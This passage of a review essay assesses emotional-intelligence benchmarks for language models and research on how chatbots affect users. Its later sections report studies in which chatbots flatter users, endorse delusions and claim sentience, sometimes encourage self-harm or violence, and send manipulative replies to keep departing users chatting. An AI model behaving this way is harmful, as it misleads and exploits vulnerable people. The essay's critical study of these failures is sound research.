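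The models did much worse when the researchers reversed the answer options, so that the scale ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire. Even ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon changed some answers, though most models kept at least 75%. Lin describes a similar result for moral dilemmas, where renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

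EmoBench presents each question's options in four orders and averages the scores. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it hides how much each model's answers change with the order. A model with an average of 60% may get the same 60% of questions right in every order, or it may get every question right in some orders and wrong in others, so that its answers depend on the order as well as the story. Publishing the share of questions that each model gets right in all four orders would distinguish these cases.

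Scores also depend on other details of the test procedure. When Paech told models to criticise their first ratings and revise them, their EQ-Bench scores rose by 9.3% on average. Weak models tended to gain more, and some models got worse. In AttuneBench, a judge model's rating of Claude Opus 4.7's replies fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when Opus also received the participant's psychological profile. In the same 25 conversations, Opus's predictions of participants' preferences were the best from any model in any version of the test. Lubrano and colleagues attribute the fall to the format of Opus's output. If they are right, the rating fell by nearly 40% for a reason unrelated to emotional intelligence.

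A model can also choose an answer by ruling out the others, as in the EmoBench item where pride is the only pleasant option. Builders could measure how much this helps by removing the stories and leaving only the questions and options. If a model that gets 75% of the dilemmas right still gets 60% without the stories, it is mostly recognising which advice sounds wise. A more demanding check is to change the story slightly. Lin cites studies in which models that passed a test about a person's false belief failed it when the researchers made the container in the story transparent, so that the person could see what was inside. Builders could change EmoBench's story about Susan's job offer in a similar way. A model that follows the story should change its answer if Susan's mother already knows about the offer, but not if she is wearing a different coat.

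### Several abilities or dissimilar measures

Lv and colleagues, who built FACET, and Lubrano and colleagues found that models' rankings change from one measure to the next. Both teams conclude that emotional intelligence in models consists of separate skills. Random error can also change the rankings. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.40, would correlate at only about 0.40. Lin gives the general rule that a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.63 in this example.

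Differences in format can split rankings too. Lubrano and colleagues publish correlations between AttuneBench's measures, some of which are in the table.

| Measures | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two ways of scoring how a model ranked the replies | The same rankings | 0.89 |
| Two ways of scoring mood tags | The same tags | 0.61 |
| What a reply did, and what the participant wanted | The yes/no format | 0.60 |
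| Which reply the participant preferred, and what the participant wanted | The subject, which is the participant's preferences | −0.10 |
| Mood tags, and what the participant wanted | Neither | 0.11 |

Two measures of different things fall into the same group, and both use yes/no questions. The two measures about a participant's preferences don't group together, although they should if the measures captured separate emotional skills. This suggests that the groups reflect answer formats at least as much as abilities.

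These correlations come from 2,200 model-conversation pairs, so they partly reflect how easy each conversation was on each measure rather than differences between the models. Across the eleven models, the correlation between picking the preferred reply and identifying what the participant wanted is −0.36, which could easily be due to chance.

Lubrano and colleagues grouped the conversations by which of eight chatbots the participant had talked to, then ranked the models within each group by how well they picked the preferred reply. The correlation between these rankings averaged 0.82, so this measure detects a stable difference between models, not only error. The difference could be in how well models predict what people want, or just in how often they pick replies written by humans. The choice of model accounts for 20% of the variation in scores for picking the preferred reply, but only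 0.3% for exact mood tags, so a ranking of models by exact mood tags is mostly noise.

FACET's scores don't support its division between perception and cognition. Lv and colleagues put the recognition of hidden emotions under perception and crisis recognition under cognition, but across their nine models, scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.94 in Chinese and 0.87 in English. Crisis recognition and social adequacy are both under cognition, yet they correlate at only 0.12 and 0.15. Nine models are too few to establish how the tasks group together, and the last two correlations are low partly because the models' social adequacy scores vary little.

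### FACET's types of model

Lv and colleagues write that FACET has high construct validity, "evidenced by its capacity to differentiate between distinct model typologies". To find the types, they took each model's accuracy on the tasks with answer keys and its rating for written replies, put both on a common scale where 0 is the average of the nine models, and subtracted one from the other. They call a model "interactive-dominant" if its replies score higher, "cognitive-dominant" if its accuracy is higher, and "context-dependent" if the result changes with the language.

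Almost any two tests would produce such types. If nine people took a spelling test and a swimming test, a researcher could call some of them spelling-dominant and others swimming-dominant, but that wouldn't show whether either test measured intelligence. The types also aren't very consistent across languages. By the published averages, five of the nine models lean the same way in Chinese and English, and chance alone would produce four or five.

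The size of the lean is more consistent than the labels. It correlates at 0.72 between the two languages, mainly because GPT-5 leans strongly towards accuracy in both and Kimi K2 leans strongly towards written replies. This is evidence that FACET's two halves reliably measure different things. But the judge model's tendency to give lower scores to long, structured replies would also produce a consistent lean, so the result doesn't show that either half measures emotional intelligence.

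A test's ability to tell groups apart can be good evidence when researchers know beforehand that the groups differ. If experienced counsellors outscore untrained people, a test of counselling skill has passed a check it could have failed. SECEU's builders tried something like this with their three experts. Lv and colleagues defined their groups by the scores themselves, so the groups can't confirm what the scores mean. They could run a proper check by training one copy of a model on good counselling and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then seeing whether FACET ranks the first copy higher.

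### EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU

Paech reported that models' scores on EQ-Bench correlate at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two tests therefore share about 94% of their variation (0.97 squared). On the face of it, someone who knows a model's MMLU score learns little more from its EQ-Bench score.

Paech regards this as a success because he expected emotional and broad intelligence to go together in language models, which have similar designs and learn from similarly broad collections of text. He recommends EQ-Bench as a cheap stand-in for tests of broad intelligence. EQ-Bench also correlated at 0.94 with ratings based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots. The same figures are a problem for anyone who wants to measure emotional intelligence in particular, and Lubrano and colleagues say it is unclear whether EQ-Bench isolates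 it. In people, the MSCEIT 2's developers expect a correlation of only about 0.60 with other mental abilities.

EQ-Bench's 0.97 correlation with MMLU does show that it is precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones. By Lin's rule, a correlation that high requires EQ-Bench to have a reliability of at least 0.94 in this group of models.

But the figure depends heavily on which models are in the group. The weakest scored 27% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, and GPT-4 scored 86%. Shoe size and vocabulary also correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age, but the correlation would mostly disappear among ten-year-olds. Narrowing the range of models in Paech's appendix similarly weakens the correlation.

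| Models included | Number | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All with both scores | 16 | 0.97 |
| All but the strongest and the weakest | 14 | 0.94 |
| Those scoring 36 to 53 on EQ-Bench | 9 | 0.72 |
| Those scoring 49 to 53 on EQ-Bench | 5 | 0.23 |

The table shows that the 0.97 correlation mostly reflects the gap between weak and strong models, so it is weak evidence about whether emotional intelligence differs among models of equal general ability. The last row doesn't show that the two tests are unrelated, because it covers only five models, and their scores are so close together that random error makes up much of the difference between them.

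If models have an emotional ability separate from their general ability, their scores on emotional tests should differ from what general ability predicts. A straight line fitted to the 16 models' MMLU and EQ-Bench scores predicts an EQ-Bench score of 41 for Llama 2 70B. It scored 52, and the line's typical error is about 3.5 points. Llama may be unusually good with emotions or unusually good at rating things from 0 to 10, or the gap may be due to chance. If it also did better than predicted on other emotional tests, the first explanation would become more likely.

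A partial correlation applies this idea to a whole group of models. For two emotional tests A and B and a general test G, it is

r(AB without G) = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Suppose A and B each correlate with G at 0.95. If they correlate with each other at 0.90, their partial correlation controlling for G is −0.03, and they share nothing beyond general ability. At 0.96, the partial correlation is 0.59, and they share a good deal beyond general ability. With 16 models, the margin of error is too wide to distinguish 0.90 from 0.96. Researchers would need far more models, preferably ones with similar general ability.

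The only other emotional test in Paech's comparison is SECEU, and its correlation with EQ-Bench across nine models is just 0.22. (The correlation is 0.29 using the paper's main table, which swaps two models' scores relative to the appendix.) EQ-Bench therefore agrees almost perfectly with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only weakly with a test of the same emotional ability, whereas a psychologist would hope for the reverse. Paech attributes the disagreement to his improvements, and notes that EQ-Bench agrees with the general benchmarks much better than SECEU does. SECEU probably is the worse test, since it seems to reward dividing the points evenly, but agreement with MMLU can't show that EQ-Bench measures emotion better.

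Paech himself suggested giving models the standard human tests of emotional intelligence and comparing the results with their EQ-Bench scores. That would be a fairer test, particularly with control questions in EQ-Bench's format, such as rating from 0 to 10 how likely each of four faults is to have stopped a car. If the car questions predicted EQ-Bench scores as well as the STEU did, EQ-Bench would be measuring careful reading and skill with rating scales more than an understanding of emotion.

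### Human questionnaires and what models do

Jung and colleagues also tested whether models' answers to questionnaires match their behaviour. To measure sexism, they had each model write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations, and counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "brilliant" for men. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in being black or white, and compared the areas' incomes, unemployment and similar figures. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas, and used GPT-4o to judge which course of action the advice favoured.

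Scores on the different questionnaires were correlated in three ways known from research on people, but none of the correlations was firm. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, and the other two correlations were 0.43 and −0.37. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48, positive or negative, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

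The scores' correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism, so the models that gave the least prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

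The measure of sexism in the letters is also flawed. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about Kelly uses "her" where a letter about Joseph uses "his", so grammar alone makes the letters about women look more stereotyped. The neighbourhood task doesn't have this problem and showed the same kind of mismatch, so the overall finding probably stands.

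The finding doesn't apply directly to tests of emotional intelligence, because Jung and colleagues studied attitude questionnaires, which have no right answers. The STEU and EmoBench have answer keys and leave little room for answers that make a model look good. Even so, a test of emotional intelligence can agree with related tests and still fail to predict what a model does. GPT-5's high accuracy and poorly rated replies on FACET may be an example.

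Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about human questionnaires. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations, with questions on how useful and easy to use the recommendations are and whether the respondent intends to buy again. They report that the answers generally met the usual validity criteria, though Llama 2 fell short on one, and that the newer models did better than the older ones. They treat this as evidence of psychological reasoning, which they associate with emotional intelligence.

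Their method makes coherent answers likely. Because a model tends to give the same answers every time, the researchers varied its responses by picking a random question and filling in a random answer. The model then answered the other questions one by one, with all the earlier answers included in the conversation. If the random answer is that recommendations are very enjoyable, a model that continues the pattern will also choose answers saying that they are useful and that it will buy again. Over many runs, the answers will correlate much as people's do. This shows that the model has learned which opinions usually go together, but not that it holds them, and it doesn't test knowledge of emotion. Lin warns that this kind of consistency may be a property of the conversation rather than the model. Jung and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each question separately.

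The two studies also differ in what they count as a respondent. Li, Lin and colleagues turn one model into many respondents. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one respondent, which leaves too few for factor analysis. They didn't attempt it, because nobody has settled what a proper sample of language models would be.

Lin's framework combines ideas from psychological testing about what a score means with ideas from experimental research about whether a study's design supports its conclusion about cause and effect. Benchmarks for emotional intelligence need both. Lin warns, for instance, that researchers can mistake a change caused by an unannounced model update for an effect of their experiment.

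### Stating the links in advance

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that benchmark builders should start from a nomological network, a set of stated, testable links between an ability and other measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed such networks in 1955. In their view, a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its links to particular tasks and other abilities, and a test is valid if its scores follow those links.

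Freiesleben compares this with two later accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the differences in scores. For language models, this would require finding emotional intelligence inside the network. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly identified narrower things, such as the representation of a landmark or the steps for adding two numbers. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies each use of a score. Freiesleben finds their account too vague about what the test is meant to measure.

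A network for emotional intelligence could include the following predictions:

- Scores on understanding emotions should correlate more strongly with tests of what other people believe than with arithmetic, among models of similar general ability.
- Two tests of the same branch should agree even if one uses multiple choice and the other uses ratings.
- Training on counselling conversations should improve replies to distressed users without improving answers about chemistry.
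- Models that are good at managing emotions should get better ratings from the people they reply to.

These are useful because any of them could turn out false. They would also be easier to test with models than with people, because researchers can run dozens of tests on the same model, whereas people get tired and have limited time.

Borsboom objects to networks because few psychological terms have links precise enough to define them. Freiesleben would start a network for AI from the established model of human abilities, partly because people who hear that an AI model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. He accepts that the links may be different in AI models, but this makes a failed prediction ambiguous. If EQ-Bench correlates with MMLU at 0.97 when the human figure is 0.60, the test may be poor, or emotional and general ability may be less separate in language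 models. Several different emotional tests would have to show the same result before the second explanation became convincing.

### Whether performance is enough

Many builders would say that this asks too much, since people judge a calculator by its answers and not by whether it understands numbers. Lv and colleagues hold that observable competence is what counts. On that view, a chatbot that recognises a suicidal user has done what matters, even if it didn't get there the way a counsellor would.

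The argument is strong when the test closely resembles the job. If a clinic wants software to sort messages by risk, it mostly needs to know how accurate the software is on a large, fresh sample of the clinic's own messages. Lin largely agrees, and holds that the evidence needed depends on the claim. Using a model as a tool to label emotions in a text requires accuracy and stable answers. Saying that the model has a psychological trait requires evidence about the trait, and saying that it works the way a human mind does also requires evidence about its internal processes.

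Even someone who cares only about performance needs to check whether scores on a general benchmark depend on contamination, wording or option order, and needs some evidence that good scores go with good performance on other tasks. EmoBench's 200 dilemmas are useful as evidence of how a model will handle situations that aren't in the test. A model that recognised the items, or changed its answers when the options were reordered, would perform well on the benchmark and unpredictably elsewhere.

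A benchmark's name can also mislead. Freiesleben notes that people generalise broadly from words such as "reasoning", and the term "emotional intelligence" encourages them to do the same. Someone who reads that a model has high emotional intelligence may expect it to be tactful, notice distress and know when to keep quiet, although it may only have matched 60 sets of ratings chosen by one researcher. Builders who want to rely on performance alone could avoid most of the dispute by naming the benchmark after its task, for example "predicting the emotions of characters in tense dialogues".

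## Checking whether high scores mean better outcomes for users

The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about whether talking to a high-scoring model is good for people, because they stop measuring when the conversation ends. Since 2025, other researchers have studied chatbot users over weeks or months and found several ways an emotionally skilled chatbot can fail them.

### Predicting, pleasing and helping

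Suppose Nadia is tired and skips her friend Priya's birthday dinner without warning. Priya is furious, and Nadia tells a chatbot that Priya is overreacting. The chatbot can predict that Nadia wants to hear she did nothing wrong, and it can please her by saying so. It helps her if it sympathises with how tired she was and then gets her to see the evening from Priya's side, so that she apologises and keeps the friendship.

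A model can predict well, please the user or help her without doing the other two. If it agrees with everybody, it will please Nadia without predicting anything. A model that reads her perfectly may still decline to flatter her. AttuneBench mostly measures how well a model predicts, while users' ratings mostly measure how much it pleases them. To measure whether the model helped Nadia, someone would have to find out later how things went with Priya.

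*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment similar to Nadia's case. In it, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, and half got one that didn't automatically take their side. On scales from 1 to 7, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these differences. People who used it also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

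The experiment measured people's intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Nobody judged who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts either, so some may have been right not to apologise. But in another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusion.

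Ordinary chatbots behave this way too. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be at fault, 11 models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time on average.

### Warmer models and wrong answers

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth itself makes a model less reliable. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

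Training for warmth raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

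In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They trained models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. In the table, CounselBench tests empathy by having GPT-4o grade replies to counselling questions. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers to questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine.

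| Model | Training | CounselBench | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3.47 | 74 | 66 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original replies | 3.25 | 65 | 64 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm replies | 4.28 | 65 | 60 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 3.55 | 73 | 49 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original replies | 3.19 | 70 | 35 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm replies | 4.49 | 71 | 44 | 59 |

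Training on these conversations can lower accuracy by itself, since accuracy fell even when the replies were not warm. Shi and colleagues therefore blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. But Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, and those models did about as well as before or better. The original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so they may have been worse to learn from than GPT-4o's rewrites.

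Other results from Shi and colleagues also suggest that warmth can hurt performance. When they instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm, without any training, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this drop. They also trained three models on examples closer to the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the models trained to be warm throughout scored 7 to 29 points lower than those trained to vary their tone. So a model can probably be both warm and accurate if its developer doesn't train it to be warm about everything.

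Whatever the cause, the table shows that choosing a model by its empathy score can mean choosing a less accurate one. The warm version of Llama scores much higher on CounselBench than the untrained version, but it gives more wrong answers on all three factual tests.

### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious harms on record come from very long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. Samuel Paech of EQ-Bench is a co-author. The team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and used a language model to apply them to every message. The model's coding agreed moderately well with the team's own (kappa = 0.57).

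More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. The chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations in which either side expressed romantic interest went on for more than twice as long afterwards.

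Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of those cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56.4%, but in 9.9% it encouraged or enabled self-harm. Another 82 messages contained thoughts of violence against others. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, since they also report that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

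These chatbots often reflected and validated users' feelings, which would score well on a test of empathy, while also endorsing false and dangerous beliefs. FACET's crisis task wouldn't detect this, because a model can grade someone's suicide risk correctly and still go along with their false beliefs after hundreds of messages.

The logs can't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions, because the team selected people who had come to harm, without a comparison group of heavy users who were fine. But the logs do show which behaviours to test for. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, argues that such tests need long conversations that resemble how vulnerable people use chatbots.

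### Trials of loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of topic. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after accounting for differences at the start.

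The participants chose how long to chat, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The comparison between voices is more reliable because participants were assigned to them at random. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, which is evidence in favour of emotional expressiveness. Participants' loneliness fell a little over the month, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season may explain the drop.

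Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about its own feelings and tried to befriend the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones in the main trial.

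| Outcome | Effect of the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 (no clear difference) |

People felt much better understood by the friendly versions but were no healthier for using them. A benchmark based on whether users felt understood would therefore favour these versions. So would one that collects ratings after a single conversation, because the friendly versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues more generally that comfort shows up immediately in the ratings developers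 train on, while any effect on people's long-term ability to handle their emotions is much harder to see.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Random variation in ratings would produce many of these cases anyway, so the difference between versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

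Two newer papers suggest that AI companions can harm users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced contact with people, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports benefits from stopping. Other papers found little effect or a beneficial one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

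### Trials in which chatbots helped

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. They were less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. The control group's loneliness also declined over the week, so the gradual improvement isn't evidence that the chatbot helped, but the drop in loneliness after each conversation probably is.

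The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. In ten trials with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. In eight trials, the chatbots had no clear effect on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises another analysis, of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, which found a smaller reduction in depression, of 0.26 standard deviations, and a reduction of 0.19 in anxiety.

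*The Digital Mirror* describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of a newer, generative chatbot, with 210 patients and a month of treatment. According to Moore and colleagues, symptoms fell significantly compared with a waiting list.

These trials show that a chatbot can help some people, at least for a few weeks. They provide little evidence about emotional intelligence, because the chatbots gave users structured exercises as well as sympathy. Many of the control groups were given a book, put on a waiting list or given nothing, so the trials can't show whether a more perceptive chatbot would have helped more than a clumsy one with the same exercises.

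### Reading emotions in order to exploit them

Managing people's emotions does not necessarily serve their goals. A person who can tell that a friend feels guilty about leaving can reassure the friend or use the guilt to make them stay.

Some companion apps manipulate users who say goodbye, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers, who also worked on the favourable study of loneliness, had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, chat for four exchanges and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, so a companion app can evidently do without such replies.

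The team then had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which it sent one of six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| The user hasn't answered it yet | 55 | 1.5 |
| It grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction | 63 | 1.6 |
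| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain any of the effect. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the user repeated their wish to leave. A company that judged its chatbot by how long people used it would count the extra minutes as success.

The manipulative replies were fixed sentences, so the chatbot didn't need to read anyone's emotions to send them. A model that could tell guilt from curiosity would probably choose more effective ones, but this experiment didn't test that. Predicting what would comfort a lonely user takes much the same knowledge as predicting what would keep that user online, and existing benchmarks wouldn't distinguish between these two uses.

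### The study that nobody has run

No published study appears to have correlated models' scores on an emotional intelligence benchmark with what later happened to their users. The benchmarks compare many models but don't follow the people who use them. The trials that do follow users compare a few versions of one or two chatbots and don't report benchmark scores.

The missing study would randomly assign people to one of about 20 models, with 200 people per model and a few hundred more who get no chatbot. It would need about as many participants as Kirk and colleagues recruited. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a small version of this design, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. Before the larger study began, researchers would run EmoBench, FACET, AttuneBench, EQ-Bench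 and a test of general knowledge on the exact model versions participants would use.

Participants would use their model for twelve weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off, and answer questions again three months later. Most of the outcome measures already exist, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists several that OpenAI and MIT used.

| Outcome | Measure |
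|---|---|
| Pleasure | Ratings after each conversation |
| Loneliness | ULS-8 questionnaire |
| Well-being, depression and anxiety | WHO-5 and PHQ-GAD-4 questionnaires |
| Contact with people | Lubben-6 questionnaire |
| Dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 and PCUS questionnaires |
| Conflicts | Whether the user made up with the other person, by both accounts if both agree |
| Accuracy | Whether the user left with a false belief that the chatbot could have corrected |

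The number of models matters as much as the number of people, because each model has only one score per benchmark. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Differences in well-being may also be tiny. Suppose the models' true effects vary by 0.05 standard deviations. With 200 users per model, the random error in each model's average would be about 0.04, even if starting scores explained nearly two-thirds of the differences between people. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.46, just above the 0.44 threshold. Including pairs of models that differ only in warmth would help, since their effects on users should vary more while their general ability stays similar.

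If the benchmarks predicted ratings but not loneliness or repaired friendships, they would be measuring how well models please people. A separate emotional benchmark would also add nothing to predictions of well-being if it predicted well-being only as well as the general-knowledge test does.

Even this study would probably miss rare but severe harms. If a chatbot drew one user in 10,000 into a delusion, a trial of 4,000 people would probably include no cases, and it would be wrong to recruit people at high risk to find out. To study such harms, researchers need chat logs, incident reports from companies and tests with simulated users.

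Lubrano and colleagues write that AttuneBench is not for validating models for clinical mental-health use or for deciding whether to deploy them where safety is critical. A high score means that a model accurately predicted participants' preferences in 200 conversations. The researchers advise anyone who uses the benchmark to add a safety review specific to the setting. For a clinic, that would include checking what the model does when a patient wants it to agree with something dangerous.
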